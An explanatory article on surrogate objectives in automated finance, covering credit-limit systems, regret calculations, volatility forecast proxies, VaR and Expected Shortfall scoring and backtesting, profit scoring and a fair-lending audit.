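# Surrogate objectives in automated financial decisions: what systems optimise when the true objective cannot be measured in time

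## What a decision system is meant to achieve and what it optimises

A surrogate objective is the function that an automated decision system maximises or minimises in place of the result its owner wants. Surrogates are common in finance, where software sets credit limits, blocks suspicious payments, executes trades and builds portfolios. The owner often cannot usefully measure success when the software must act, so the designers choose a quantity they can compute and the software optimises that. This quantity and the result the owner wants can favour different actions, in which case somebody loses money.

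A bank might use an automated system to set its credit card limits. The bank wants to profit over the life of each account without harming the customer, but the system minimises predicted default within the next twelve months.

Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2018) explain in *Do Banks Pass Through Credit Expansions to Consumers Who Want to Borrow?* that most card lenders use scorecards, which are statistical models that relate cardholder characteristics and contract terms to outcomes such as default and profitability. The most common external score in the United States, FICO, runs from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a lower probability of default. A bank might give a $2,000 limit to customers who score below 720 and $5,000 to everyone else. Some banks still leave the decision to people. *Automating Credit Card Limit Adjustments Using Machine Learning* (2025) describes the Venezuelan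 bank Venezolano de Crédito, where committees traditionally decided on limit adjustments, and proposes a model to take over most of that work.

"Default within twelve months" combines two conventions, one for what counts as default and one for the time horizon. In its glossary entry *default*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lending in the UK, sets the threshold at more than 90 days past the due date for some loans and 180 days for others. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes international capital rules under which banks that use their own risk models estimate a one-year probability of default for each pool of retail loans. These banks therefore already have a twelve-month default model, regardless of what they want from their card business.

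### The ideal rule and its replacement

Some notation makes the gap exact. Let x be the information available at decision time, here the customer's file. Let a be the action, a limit from some permitted set. Let y be the outcome, meaning everything that later happens because of the account: spending, interest, arrears, hardship. The true objective U(a, y) gives each combination of action and outcome a number. For this bank,

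U(a, y) = profit(a, y) − λ × harm(a, y)

where λ is the profit that the bank would give up to spare a customer one unit of harm. U belongs to the owner, and another lender could attach a different U to the same action. Large retail platforms, for instance, set personalised limits partly to stimulate purchases, as Leung, Li and Wu (2025), in *Distribution-valued Causal Machine Learning*, describe, so for them sales would enter U as well.

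The ideal rule takes the action with the highest expected value of U given the information:

best action = the a that maximises Σ p(y | x, a) × U(a, y), summed over all outcomes y

Here p(y | x, a) is the probability of outcome y for a customer with file x who receives limit a. The system in the example does something else. It maximises a surrogate S:

S(x, a) = −P(default within twelve months | x, a)

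S leaves out income, anything that happens after month twelve, and any harm short of default. Optimising S alone would also set every credit limit at zero, because a customer with no credit cannot default on it. In practice, the bank has to add another requirement, such as a fixed amount of new credit to issue each quarter.

The outcome distribution p(y | x, a) includes the action a because a credit limit can change how customers borrow, as well as capping the bank's exposure. Agarwal and colleagues studied 743 credit score cutoffs across 8.5 million US cards, comparing similar customers just above and just below each cutoff who had different limits. Among customers with scores of 660 or less, an extra dollar of limit raised borrowing on the card by 58 cents after twelve months, and higher limits sharply reduced the bank's profit from lending to them. Customers with scores above 740 used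 a higher limit on one card to move debt from their other cards, and their total borrowing did not change.

When U consists only of profit, lenders can get fairly close to the ideal rule. *Calculating optimal limits for transacting credit card customers* (2015) writes expected profit as a function of the limit, with a charge for funding that limit, and looks for the permitted limit that maximises profit. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a bank should likewise raise the limit until the marginal profit is zero. They find that actual limits are close to those the model implies, so real banks probably do better on profit than the crude system in the example. Their model of the bank leaves out the harm term, so the finding does not apply to harm.

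### Why an uncertain future does not force a surrogate

The bank would not need a surrogate for future profit and harm if it knew the probability of each outcome. A casino can set the payout on a roulette bet without a stand-in for profit because it knows the odds, even though it doesn't know where the ball will land. Expected utility deals with uncertainty in the same way. If the bank knew p(y | x, a) for every file and every limit, it could compute the ideal rule today, and that rule would be right even though some accounts would still go bad.

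*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice as minimising a loss rather than maximising a value. This rule is optimal if it uses the true conditional probabilities, but the paper notes that real predictions typically fail to supply them. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of problem. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, an example taken from Kleinberg and colleagues, needs only a forecast of rain, because the umbrella does not affect the weather and everyone knows what an umbrella does. A physician deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know what the drug will change for this patient. Setting a card limit is more like prescribing the drug, because the limit affects borrowing.

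The difficulty is learning how U depends on x and a. A bank learns this from past accounts, which requires past values of U. Those values can be inadequate in four ways.

- Nobody may have measured U. The account records show interest and missed payments, but they contain no entry for a customer who cuts back on food to make the minimum payment.
- The value of U may come too late to guide the decisions that need it. In personal lending, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Treatment-DML*, point out, lenders who care about a customer's lifetime value face long repayment cycles, which are one reason why they often cannot run randomised trials.
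- The bank observes U only for the action it took. A customer who received a £1,000 limit leaves no record of what the same person would have spent with £3,000, a gap that Leung and colleagues treat as the central obstacle to finding the best limit.
- The world that produced the old values may have changed. In the autumn of 2008 lenders and borrowers were revising their expectations about the economy, and a default model fitted to the accounts of 2006 may have described people who no longer behaved that way.

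Several of these problems can occur at once. For example, harm to card customers is largely unmeasured, and much of it occurs years after the bank sets the credit limit. Waiting helps with only some of them. A bank that waits long enough will learn the lifetime profit on an account, but it will never learn what the profit would have been under a different limit.

### Regret, with numbers

The loss from optimising a surrogate is called regret. It is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action chosen, both measured by the true objective. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, define it for any decision. Let f be the true objective and f̂ the function that the decision-maker maximises instead. If x₁ maximises f and x₂ maximises f̂, the regret is f(x₁) − f(x₂). (Their x corresponds to the action a here.)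 The definition applies whether f̂ is an inaccurate estimate of f or measures something else.

Suppose the bank can give a £2,000 limit increase to only one of three candidates. A default costs the bank £1,000 and, for simplicity, can happen only in the first year. The other figures cover the remaining life of the account, and the harm column already includes the weight λ. All the figures are invented.

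| Who receives the increase | Predicted default | Extra income | Expected default loss | Expected profit | Harm | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, who pays in full every month | 1% | £20 | £10 | £10 | £0 | £10 |
| B, who sometimes borrows and then repays | 3% | £120 | £30 | £90 | £0 | £90 |
| C, who pays the minimum for years | 2% | £180 | £20 | £160 | £220 | −£60 |

The ideal rule gives the increase to B. The system minimises predicted default, so it gives the increase to A, and its regret is £90 − £10 = £80. A system that maximised expected profit would choose C, with a regret of £90 − (−£60) = £150. In this case, replacing the default target with a profit target increases the regret, even though profit seems closer to what the bank wants.

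If B receives the increase and then defaults, the bank loses money, but this bad luck does not count as regret because the bank made the best choice it could with the information it had. A surrogate can be inaccurate and still have zero regret, as long as it ranks the best action first. If A had brought in £150 of extra income instead of £20, the default-minimising system would have made the ideal choice even though it ignores income. The table treats customers' behaviour as fixed, but people may adapt to whatever a lender rewards, which is the problem behind Goodhart's law.

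The UK regulator, the FCA, uses the term persistent debt for customer C's situation, in which a customer has paid more in interest and charges than towards the balance over 18 months. In *Credit cards, financial difficulty and persistent debt* (2026), the debt charity StepChange estimates from a survey of 6,402 adults that 2.5 million people, or 5% of UK adults, are in this position. More than half of them pay the minimum or less in most months. The FCA concluded in a 2015–16 market study, which StepChange cites, that long-term card debt of this sort can be a poor outcome for customers and profitable for firms.

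A default model would catch some of them. One in five people in persistent debt reported late fees or default charges on some credit product in the previous three months, against 4% of all adults, so the harm and the measured risk overlap. The bank does not, however, have the £220 figure in the table. StepChange, which campaigns for tighter rules, relies here on what people report about themselves, and its figures show an association between card debt and hardship but not how much of the hardship the cards cause.

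### Forecasts, constraints and other neighbours

A forecast is a claim about the world. "This customer has a 3% chance of default" may be accurate or inaccurate, but it recommends nothing until somebody ranks actions by it, and only then does it serve as a surrogate objective. Lenders have traditionally kept the two apart: *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022) notes that credit scoring usually runs as a standalone prediction task inside underwriting, the process that ends in a lending decision. (The paper proposes to merge them into one problem, in which the system learns from the results of its own decisions.)

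A better forecast therefore need not bring better decisions. Liu and colleagues discuss work by Black and colleagues (2003) on a US programme that sends unemployed people to mandatory training and job services if a model predicts that they will stay on benefits for a long time. The model predicted this better than earlier models in other states, but predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much a person gained from the services. Even a good forecast was therefore a poor surrogate for an agency that wanted to help those who would gain most, though an agency that wanted to reach the worst-off first could defend the same rule.

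A constraint removes actions from the permitted set without changing the ranking of the rest. Under an agreement between the FCA and the industry, UK card firms should not raise the limit of a customer in financial difficulty, which includes persistent debt. This rules out C in the table, provided the bank has identified C's difficulty. The profit-maximising system then chooses B, and its regret falls from £150 to zero. The default-minimising system still chooses A, with a regret of £80, because the agreement permits A. But the bank may not have identified C's difficulty. In StepChange's survey, 44% of cardholders in persistent debt had been offered a higher limit in the past year, compared with 38% of other cardholders. StepChange says some of these offers may have been made before the firm spotted the difficulty, or on a different card.

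Machine learning has a similar term, surrogate loss, for a training loss that replaces a known loss that is harder to minimise. For example, a developer who wants as few wrong classifications as possible may train the model on a smooth penalty, because a raw count of errors gives the training procedure no slope to follow. Unlike the bank, which cannot look up the harm it did, the developer can still count the errors on any labelled case afterwards.

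Finally, much of the debate about fair lending concerns proxies for a protected trait, such as a postcode, which can stand in for race even when the lender has deleted race from the file. Such a proxy is one of the inputs in x, whereas a surrogate objective replaces U. A lender can fix either problem without fixing the other. It might, for example, measure lifetime profit perfectly and still discriminate by postcode. A proxy can also stand in for the goal. Liu and colleagues give the example of health programmes that enrol patients by predicted medical cost, because billing records show costs but not how ill a patient is.

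## Quantities that exist but cannot be observed: volatility and tail risk

A lender could in principle measure more of the harm to its card customers by surveying them, but nobody can directly observe the volatility of a financial asset, even afterwards. Suppose a fund wants its holding in a stock index to move the fund's value by about 1% on a typical day. Each evening its software forecasts the index's volatility and divides 1% by the forecast to get the share of the fund's money to put in the index. If true volatility is 2%, that share should be half. The fund wants to use the most accurate of several forecasting models, but it has no record of true volatility to check them against. It has to score them against a proxy, and a poorly chosen scoring rule can lead it to keep a less accurate model.

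### Stand-ins for the variance of a day's return

Variance, the square of volatility, is the expected squared distance between a return and its mean. A day's variance therefore depends on all the returns that were possible that day, but the market produces only one of them. A fall of 0.3% could come from a calm day, or from a volatile day on which the price happened to finish near where it started. Later returns can't establish which kind of day it was, because the variance may have changed by then.

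Let r be the day's return and σ² its variance, given everything the forecaster knew the evening before. The average daily return is close to zero, so analysts usually treat it as zero, which makes σ² the expected value of r². The squared return is therefore an unbiased proxy for the variance, meaning that it is right on average, but on a single day it can be far from σ². If returns are normally distributed, r² is less than half of σ² on 52% of days and more than 2.7 times σ² on 10% of days.

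Intraday prices give a better proxy, called realised variance. To calculate it, an analyst divides the trading day into m equal intervals, squares the return over each and adds up the squares. *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies* (Patton, 2011) studies how noise in such proxies affects comparisons between forecasts. In the simplest setting, where the price has no jumps and volatility is constant during the day, the squared daily return has a mean squared error of 2σ⁴ and realised variance has one of 2σ⁴/m. Five-minute returns on the New York Stock Exchange give m = 78.

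A third proxy is the gap between the day's highest and lowest price. Once rescaled, it has about a fifth of the squared return's error, though the correct scale depends on how prices move. Patton notes that reliable high-frequency prices do not exist for most assets, so many forecasters have to use a noisy proxy.

### Loss functions that survive the noise

A loss function penalises each forecast according to how far it was from the outcome. Patton calls a loss function robust if it ranks any two forecasts the same way, on average, whether the analyst uses the true variance or any unbiased proxy for it.

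Squared error is robust. Let h be the forecast and w the proxy, and write w = σ² + u, where the noise u averages zero given what the forecaster knew. Then

(w − h)² = (σ² − h)² + 2u(σ² − h) + u²

The forecaster fixed h the evening before, so the middle term averages zero. This leaves

E[(w − h)²] = (σ² − h)² + E[u²]

The noise adds the same amount, E[u²], to the penalty of every forecast, so all the forecasts look worse than they are, but their ranking stays the same.

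Absolute error, |w − h|, is not robust. Researchers often chose it so that a few extreme days would not decide a comparison. If they could observe σ², the best forecast under absolute error would be σ² itself. With a proxy w, the best forecast is the median of w, because raising h slightly increases the error on days when w is below h and reduces it on days when w is above, and these effects balance when the two kinds of day are equally common. If the proxy is r² and returns are normal, w is σ² times the square of a standard normal variable. That variable lies within 0.6745 of zero half the time, so its square has a median of 0.6745², or about 0.455. The forecast with the lowest absolute error is therefore about 0.455σ².

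Suppose the true variance is 1. Measured against the squared return, a model that forecasts exactly 1 every day has an average absolute error of 0.97, while a model that forecasts 0.455 has an error of 0.86. A fund that chose the model with the lower error would reject the perfect one, underestimate volatility by about a third and hold a position 48% larger than it intended.

In the 2007 working version of the article, Patton calculates the best forecast under other common loss functions as a multiple of the true variance. He models fat-tailed returns, which have more extreme days than normally distributed returns, using a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom.

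| Loss function | Squared return, normal | Squared return, fat-tailed | Five-minute realised variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QLIKE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Absolute error | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Squared error of volatilities | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Squared error of logarithms | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Squared proportional error | 3.00 | 6.00 | 1.03 |

A good proxy nearly removes the problem, at least in the simple setting behind the last column. With squared returns as the proxy, the forecast that scores best can range from about a quarter of the true variance to three times the true variance, depending on the loss function. This helps to explain why published comparisons of volatility models so often disagreed.

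QLIKE, the other robust function in the table, is log h + w/h. The proxy appears only in w/h, so averaging over the noise simply replaces w with σ². Patton proves that every robust loss function works in a similar way. Under some technical conditions, it must have the form

A(h) + B(w) + C(h)(w − h)

where C is a decreasing function and A is its antiderivative. B(w) is the same for every forecast, and in the remaining terms the proxy is only ever multiplied by something the forecaster had already fixed. Squared error is the only robust function that depends on the difference w − h alone, and QLIKE is the only one that depends on the ratio w/h alone. QLIKE penalises forecasts that are too low more heavily than those that are too high, which may suit a fund that worries most about holding too much.

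Patton does not claim that absolute error is always a mistake. Someone whose costs rise with the absolute gap between r² and the forecast should want the median. The mistake is to score forecasts of the variance with a function that rewards forecasting something else.

### Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall

A bank's risk managers care more about very bad days than typical ones, and they rely mainly on two measures. Let L be the loss on a portfolio over some period, such as a day, and α a confidence level, such as 99%.

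- Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the smallest amount that the loss stays within with probability at least α. A one-day 99% VaR of £10 million means that the portfolio should lose more than £10 million on about one day in a hundred.
- Expected Shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases. For a continuous distribution, this is the average loss on the days when the loss exceeds VaR.

Two trading desks can both have a VaR of £10 million even if, on days when losses exceed that amount, one loses £12 million on average and the other loses £80 million. These averages are their ES figures. A desk that only has to respect a VaR limit can therefore risk rare, enormous losses without breaching it, much as a fund manager can make a risk-adjusted return look better than it is.

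VaR can also penalise diversification. Suppose two independent loans each have a 0.8% chance of losing £100. Each loan alone has a 99% VaR of zero, but together they have a 1.6% chance of at least one default, so their joint VaR is £100. The ES of a combined portfolio never exceeds the sum of the ES figures for its parts. This is one of the properties that make a risk measure "coherent". *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013), a comparison of standard measures, describes VaR's lack of coherence as a reason for the interest in ES.

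### Which tail forecasts can be scored

Like variance, VaR and ES are properties of a distribution that nobody can observe, so a bank can only compare its forecasts with the losses that occur. Whether this can identify the best forecast depends on a property called elicitability. A measure is elicitable if some scoring function (another name for a loss function, used to avoid confusion with financial losses) has an average that is lowest only for the correct forecast. Squared error elicits the mean and absolute error elicits the median, which is why they gave such different answers for r².

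VaR is elicitable. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) gives a scoring function for a forecast v:

S(v, L) = (1{v ≥ L} − α)(v − L)

The term 1{v ≥ L} equals 1 if the forecast was at least as large as the loss, and 0 otherwise. At the 99% level, each pound by which the forecast is too high adds 0.01 to the penalty, and each pound by which it is too low adds 0.99. Raising the forecast by a pound therefore increases the penalty by 0.01 on most days and reduces it by 0.99 on days when the loss was larger. The two effects balance when the forecast equals the VaR, the level that losses exceed on 1% of days.

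Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011 that ES on its own is not elicitable. His argument, which *What is the best risk measure in practice?* summarises, concerns mixtures of distributions. This example uses the 50% level to keep the arithmetic simple, so ES is the average loss over the worst half of outcomes. Portfolio X always loses £2, so its ES is £2. Portfolio Y loses £4 with probability one quarter and otherwise loses nothing. The worst half of its outcomes is split equally between losing £4 and losing nothing, so its ES is also £2.

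If a coin toss decides which portfolio the bank holds, the bank loses £4 with probability 1/8, £2 with probability 1/2 and nothing with probability 3/8. The ES, which is the average of the worst half of these outcomes, is £2.50. If a scoring function for ES existed, a forecast of £2 would have the lowest average score for X and also for Y. It would then have the lowest average score under the coin toss too, because that score is the mean of the other two. But the correct forecast is £2.50, so no such function exists.

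Variance is not elicitable on its own either. The fund in the earlier example avoids this problem by treating the mean return as zero, which makes the variance equal to the mean of r².

Some people used Gneiting's result to argue for keeping VaR, as *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) recounts. That argument lost its force when Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved that VaR and ES are elicitable as a pair. For a VaR forecast v and a positive ES forecast e, one suitable score is

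log e + [v + max(L − v, 0)/(1 − α)] / e

The average of the term in square brackets is lowest when v is the true VaR, and that minimum equals the true ES. The remaining expression has the same form as QLIKE, with the bracketed term in place of the proxy, so the best value of e is the true ES.

Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, propose using such scores to compare risk models, with a statistical test of whether the models' average scores differ. The method can compare only complete pairs of VaR and ES forecasts, as *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out, so a bank cannot use it to rank two ES models without also considering their VaR forecasts.

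Elicitability matters for comparing models, but a bank does not need it to check whether a single model is consistent with past losses, as *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) explains. For example, ES is the average of VaR over all levels above α, so a bank can test ES indirectly by testing VaR at several high levels. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) develops this approach.

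### Two and a half exceptions a year

A backtest compares a model's past forecasts with what happened. The simplest one for VaR counts exceptions, the days on which the loss exceeded the forecast. A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate 99% model should produce an average of 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions a year. A model with twice the correct exception rate will average five. With so few events, the two models can easily produce similar counts by chance.

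The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international capital standards, works through the probabilities. If exceptions occur independently, the number in a year follows a binomial distribution. For the model with twice the permitted exception rate, the chance of four or fewer is

Σ C(250, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to 4

which comes to 43.9%. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* places a bank with four or fewer exceptions in a green zone, where the result normally brings no extra capital charge. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more and landing in the amber or red zone. The guidance says that accepting green-zone results carries only a small chance of accepting an inaccurate model. That is true for a model with five times the permitted rate, which has a 0.5% chance of landing there, but it is hard to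 square with the 43.9%.

Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. More data would help. With 1,000 days and a threshold of 15 exceptions, the bank would miss the model with the doubled rate only about 10% of the time and would wrongly reject an accurate model about 8% of the time. But collecting 1,000 trading days of data takes four years, during which both the portfolio and the market are likely to change. Exceptions also tend to cluster in turbulent periods, so real data usually contain less information than the independence assumption suggests. Counting exceptions also ignores their size, so a loss just above VaR counts the same as one ten times larger. Estimating ES requires the sizes, and at the 97.5% level a year of data gives only about six losses to average.

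### What banking rules use

The current Basel standards use ES to set capital and VaR to check the models. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank with permission to use its own model calculates ES at the 97.5% level and calibrates it to a period of market stress. For normally distributed returns, this ES is almost the same as a 99% VaR (2.34 standard deviations against 2.33), but ES rises faster than VaR as the tail gets fatter.

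In the bank-wide backtest, the bank compares its one-day 99% VaR with daily profits and losses over 250 days. It counts exceptions once using its actual results and once using the results it would have had with the previous day's positions, then uses the higher count. Five exceptions raise the multiplier on the capital requirement from 1.50 to 1.70, and ten or more raise it to 2.00. The Committee chose one-day measures because a bank's positions change too much over longer periods for a fair comparison. As a result, the backtest does not directly check the stressed ES figure that determines capital.

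Individual trading desks face looser limits. A desk loses the right to use the model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. By the Basel Committee's probabilities, a desk with exceptions at the 99% level on 3% of days, three times the intended rate, would still stay within the limit of 12 in 96% of years. The 97.5% limit and a separate test of the desk's pricing model are further checks.

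Canada and Japan have already adopted these standards. The European Commission postponed them twice and in June 2026 adopted an act that temporarily changes them. The act keeps 1 January 2027 as the start date, but until the end of 2029 the pricing-model test will be used only for monitoring, with no direct effect on capital. According to the act's explanatory memorandum, the UK is expected to apply the internal-model rules from 2028. US regulators proposed in March 2026 to replace the current VaR-based measure with one based on ES, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Under the proposal, banks would use a standardised calculation unless supervisors approved their models desk by desk (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026).

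Few banks use internal models under the new standards so far. Bautzer (2026), in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, reports that the June relief has done little to encourage European banks to adopt them. The other banks use a standardised formula, which does not require them to estimate their own tail risk but may fit their portfolios less closely.

### When a noisy proxy does no harm

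A robust loss function ranks models correctly on average, but it can rank them wrongly over the limited number of days a fund has. Suppose the true variance is always 1, and one model forecasts 1 while another forecasts 1.2. Squared error favours the first model on average, but if the fund scores both against squared returns for 250 days, the second has about a 13% chance of scoring better. If the fund uses five-minute realised variance instead, that chance is negligible in the simple setting above.

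Research on proxies supports the same advice. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (2021) shows that better proxies reduce the variance of the difference between two models' scores, and finds that combining high-frequency data with QLIKE substantially improves comparisons. *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* (2021) looks for proxies that make a false ranking less likely in a limited sample, and applies them to Bitcoin. The best of its three proxies uses Huber loss, which penalises small errors by their square and large ones in a linear way, so extreme returns have less influence.

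More data does not remove the bias in a proxy. Realised variance from trading hours, for instance, leaves out price changes overnight. If a fifth of the true variance σ² arises overnight, the proxy averages 0.8σ², and a forecast of 0.8σ² will have a lower squared error against the proxy, on average, than the correct forecast of σ². Li and Patton (2013) note that the earlier justification for ranking forecasts with proxies depends on the proxy being unbiased given the information available to the forecaster.

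Robust loss functions can also rank forecasts differently when every forecast is imperfect. In his working paper, Patton compares two simple forecasts of IBM's volatility over 2,500 trading days up to 2003. One averages squared returns over the last 60 days, and the other, RiskMetrics, gives more weight to recent days. RiskMetrics does better under QLIKE, and the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level with realised variance as the proxy. The 60-day average does slightly better under squared error, but not significantly. Noise in the proxy need not be the cause, since the two functions weigh errors differently and could produce different rankings even if σ² were observable.

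A noisy proxy therefore does not distort a ranking of forecasts if it is unbiased given what the forecasters knew, the loss function is robust, and the sample is long enough for the noise to average out. The fund still has to choose the robust loss function that best matches what its errors cost. For tail risk, the realised loss serves as the proxy and the VaR and joint scores serve as the robust loss functions, but a bank with one year of data will often have too few extreme losses to tell two similar models apart.

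## Goals with no agreed measure: lending, money laundering and financial stability

Variance has an exact definition, so analysts who disagree about a forecast of it can settle the disagreement with a good proxy and enough data. A good loan and a stable financial system have no equally exact definition, and people who agree on the facts can still disagree about which outcome is better. Someone still has to choose what the software predicts, and in doing so they decide what the goal is, even if they regard the choice as a technical detail.

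### Two loans and three rankings

Consider two one-year loans of £10,000. The lender pays 4% to fund each loan, and its loss given default is 60%, so it loses £6,000 if the borrower defaults. A borrower who defaults pays no interest. Loan A charges 8% and has a 2% risk of default, while loan B charges 24% and has an 8% risk. The lender's expected profits are:

A: 0.98 × £800 − 0.02 × £6,000 − £400 = £264

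B: 0.92 × £2,400 − 0.08 × £6,000 − £400 = £1,328

A lender that ranks the loans by default risk picks A, and one that ranks them by profit picks B. If profit is the true objective, ranking by default risk has a regret of £1,064.

Ranking the loans by the borrowers' welfare can give a different order. Suppose A's borrower uses the money to pay off an expensive card balance and ends up £1,200 better off on average, while B's borrower spends it on something worth less than the interest and ends up £900 worse off. Both figures are invented and include the cost to the borrower of a possible default.

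| Option | Default risk | Lender's expected profit | Borrower's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loan | 0% | £0 | £0 |
| Loan A | 2% | £264 | £1,200 |
| Loan B | 8% | £1,328 | −£900 |

From best to worst, the order by default risk is no loan, A, B. By profit it is B, A, no loan, and by welfare it is A, no loan, B. But B might come first by welfare if its borrower needed the money to repair a van and keep a job, and the credit file would probably look the same either way.

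The lender breaks even on loan A at a default risk of 5.9% and on loan B at 23.8%. If it applies one cutoff to both kinds of loan, it will refuse some profitable loans at 24%, accept some unprofitable ones at 8%, or both.

When developers choose a measure to compare models, they also make a choice about the goal. Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* that every such measure implicitly sets a cost for each kind of error. Accuracy, the share of correct classifications, gives the same weight to lending to a defaulter as to refusing someone who would have repaid. The first mistake costs 16 times as much as the second on loan A (£6,400 including funding, against £400 in lost profit) and 3.2 times as much on loan B.

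Lombardo and colleagues give an example in which 20 cases in every 100 are positive and missing one costs nine times as much as a false alarm. A model that never flags a case is 80% accurate. Another model catches 15 of the 20 but raises 30 false alarms, so it is 65% accurate. When they weight the errors by cost, the first model scores about 30% and the second about 71%.

A lender that might not survive a bad year could still reasonably rank loans by default risk and prefer A. If a recession tripled both default rates, average losses would be similar, at £8 on A and £16 on B. If it quadrupled them, the losses would be £144 on A and £688 on B.

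### Predicting profit instead of default

Credit scoring models predict whether a borrower will default, while profit scoring models predict a loan's return. Much of the evidence comparing them comes from peer-to-peer platforms, where investors choose which loans to fund. Serrano-Cinca and Gutiérrez-Nieto (2016), in *The use of profit scoring as an alternative to credit scoring systems*, proposed replacing credit scoring with profit scoring on these platforms, partly because investors may recover some of the money from a borrower who defaults.

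*Improving Investment Suggestions for Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Lending* (2020) shows that some defaulted loans earn a higher annual return than loans repaid in full. This can happen when borrowers repay in instalments. If a borrower takes a three-year loan at 24% and misses the last three of 36 monthly payments, the lender still earns about 19% a year, even if it recovers nothing more. A fully repaid loan at 8% earns less than half as much, yet a default model learns to rank it higher.

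Profit scoring does better than credit scoring in these studies when the aim is profit. *Default or profit scoring credit systems* (2022) reports that profit scoring produced returns 24.0% higher than credit scoring on the European platform Bondora and 15.5% higher on the American platform Lending Club. Fitzpatrick and Mues (2021), in *How can lenders prosper*, conclude that investors could increase their returns by predicting the rate of return directly, and that simple linear models do this surprisingly well. They also find that combinations of models beat single models on some measures of performance but not on others.

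These results come from past loans that a platform had already approved and priced, so they leave out the applicants it rejected. They also measure investors' returns, so a loan that earned 19% a year from a borrower who then defaulted counts as a success, whatever happened to the borrower.

For lenders that care about both sides, Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, propose building separate scores for profit, p, and welfare, w, and choosing a weight α between 0 and 1, which plays much the same role as λ in the credit card example. The lender then approves every loan for which

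(1 − α)p + αw ≥ 0

With the figures in the table, loan A passes at any weight, and loan B passes only if α is below about 0.60. A lender that could make only one of the loans would choose B if α were below about 0.34 and A if it were higher. The formula does not determine what α should be, but to use it the lender must state a weight that would otherwise be implicit in the choice of target.

Errors in the scores matter in proportion to their weights. Rolf and colleagues show that the average loss from using estimated scores is at most (1 − α) times the average absolute error in the profit score plus α times the average absolute error in the welfare score. A lender that gives welfare a high weight therefore needs a good welfare score, which is the score it is least likely to have. Their tests used fisheries and about 40,000 YouTube videos. In the YouTube test, they estimated that the platform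 could raise average video quality substantially while losing almost no user engagement. The trade-off might be less favourable in lending, because the borrower pays the interest that the lender earns.

### A profit test for fair pricing

Profit can also serve as evidence about fairness. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a US online lending platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. They had the repayment records of 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and all the variables in the platform's risk model. Because US lenders generally cannot collect data on race or gender for such loans, the platform had estimated race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names.

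The audit relies on an idea from the economist Gary Becker. If a lender sets each interest rate to match the borrower's risk, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. If one group's loans earn more, the lender has probably charged that group too much for its risk. Coots and colleagues measured profit as the annualised internal rate of return, the interest rate at which the borrowers' repayments are worth exactly what the lender paid out.

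Loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, while loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. By this test, the platform's prices were more favourable to Black borrowers and men, relative to their risk.

Default rates would have been a less reliable guide. Suppose a lender estimates risk perfectly and approves everyone whose default risk is below 10%. If most approved borrowers in one group have a risk near 2% and most in another near 8%, the two groups' default rates will differ even though the lender applied the same rule to everyone. Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. Comparing average interest rates has a similar weakness, since one group may pay more only because its members are riskier.

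The most likely cause of the gaps was the risk model. The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute on the same variables, without race or gender. This model underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The platform also sought higher returns on riskier loans, but its target returns for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, so this policy should have produced the opposite gaps. When Coots and colleagues simulated every approved applicant accepting the first offer, the gaps remained, so differences in how much groups shopped around are unlikely to explain them.

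Adding race and gender to the model corrected its errors. In a simulation, this lowered the approval rate for Black borrowers by three percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. US law forbids lenders from using such a model. With this platform's data, a lender that ignored race and gender could not charge equally risky people the same.

The test covers only pricing, and only at one lender. A lender could reject minority applicants at random, price the remaining loans correctly and still pass the test. The test also doesn't measure whether a loan helped the borrower. Loan B, for example, could be priced perfectly for its risk and still leave its borrower £900 worse off.

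### Whether a measure captures its concept

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before lenders used machine learning. A questionnaire meant to measure depression might measure anxiety instead, since the two often occur in the same people. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. One part of it, discriminant validity, requires that the measure does not capture some other concept instead.

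Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns this requirement into a statistical test for cases where nobody can observe the intended outcome. A lender might want to predict whether customers can comfortably afford a loan. It can't observe this directly, but it could use several permissible proxies, such as missed household bills, repeated overdraft use and requests for debt advice. It would also name an impermissible proxy, which the score should not be predicting, such as race or whether the customer is in the more profitable half of the loan book.

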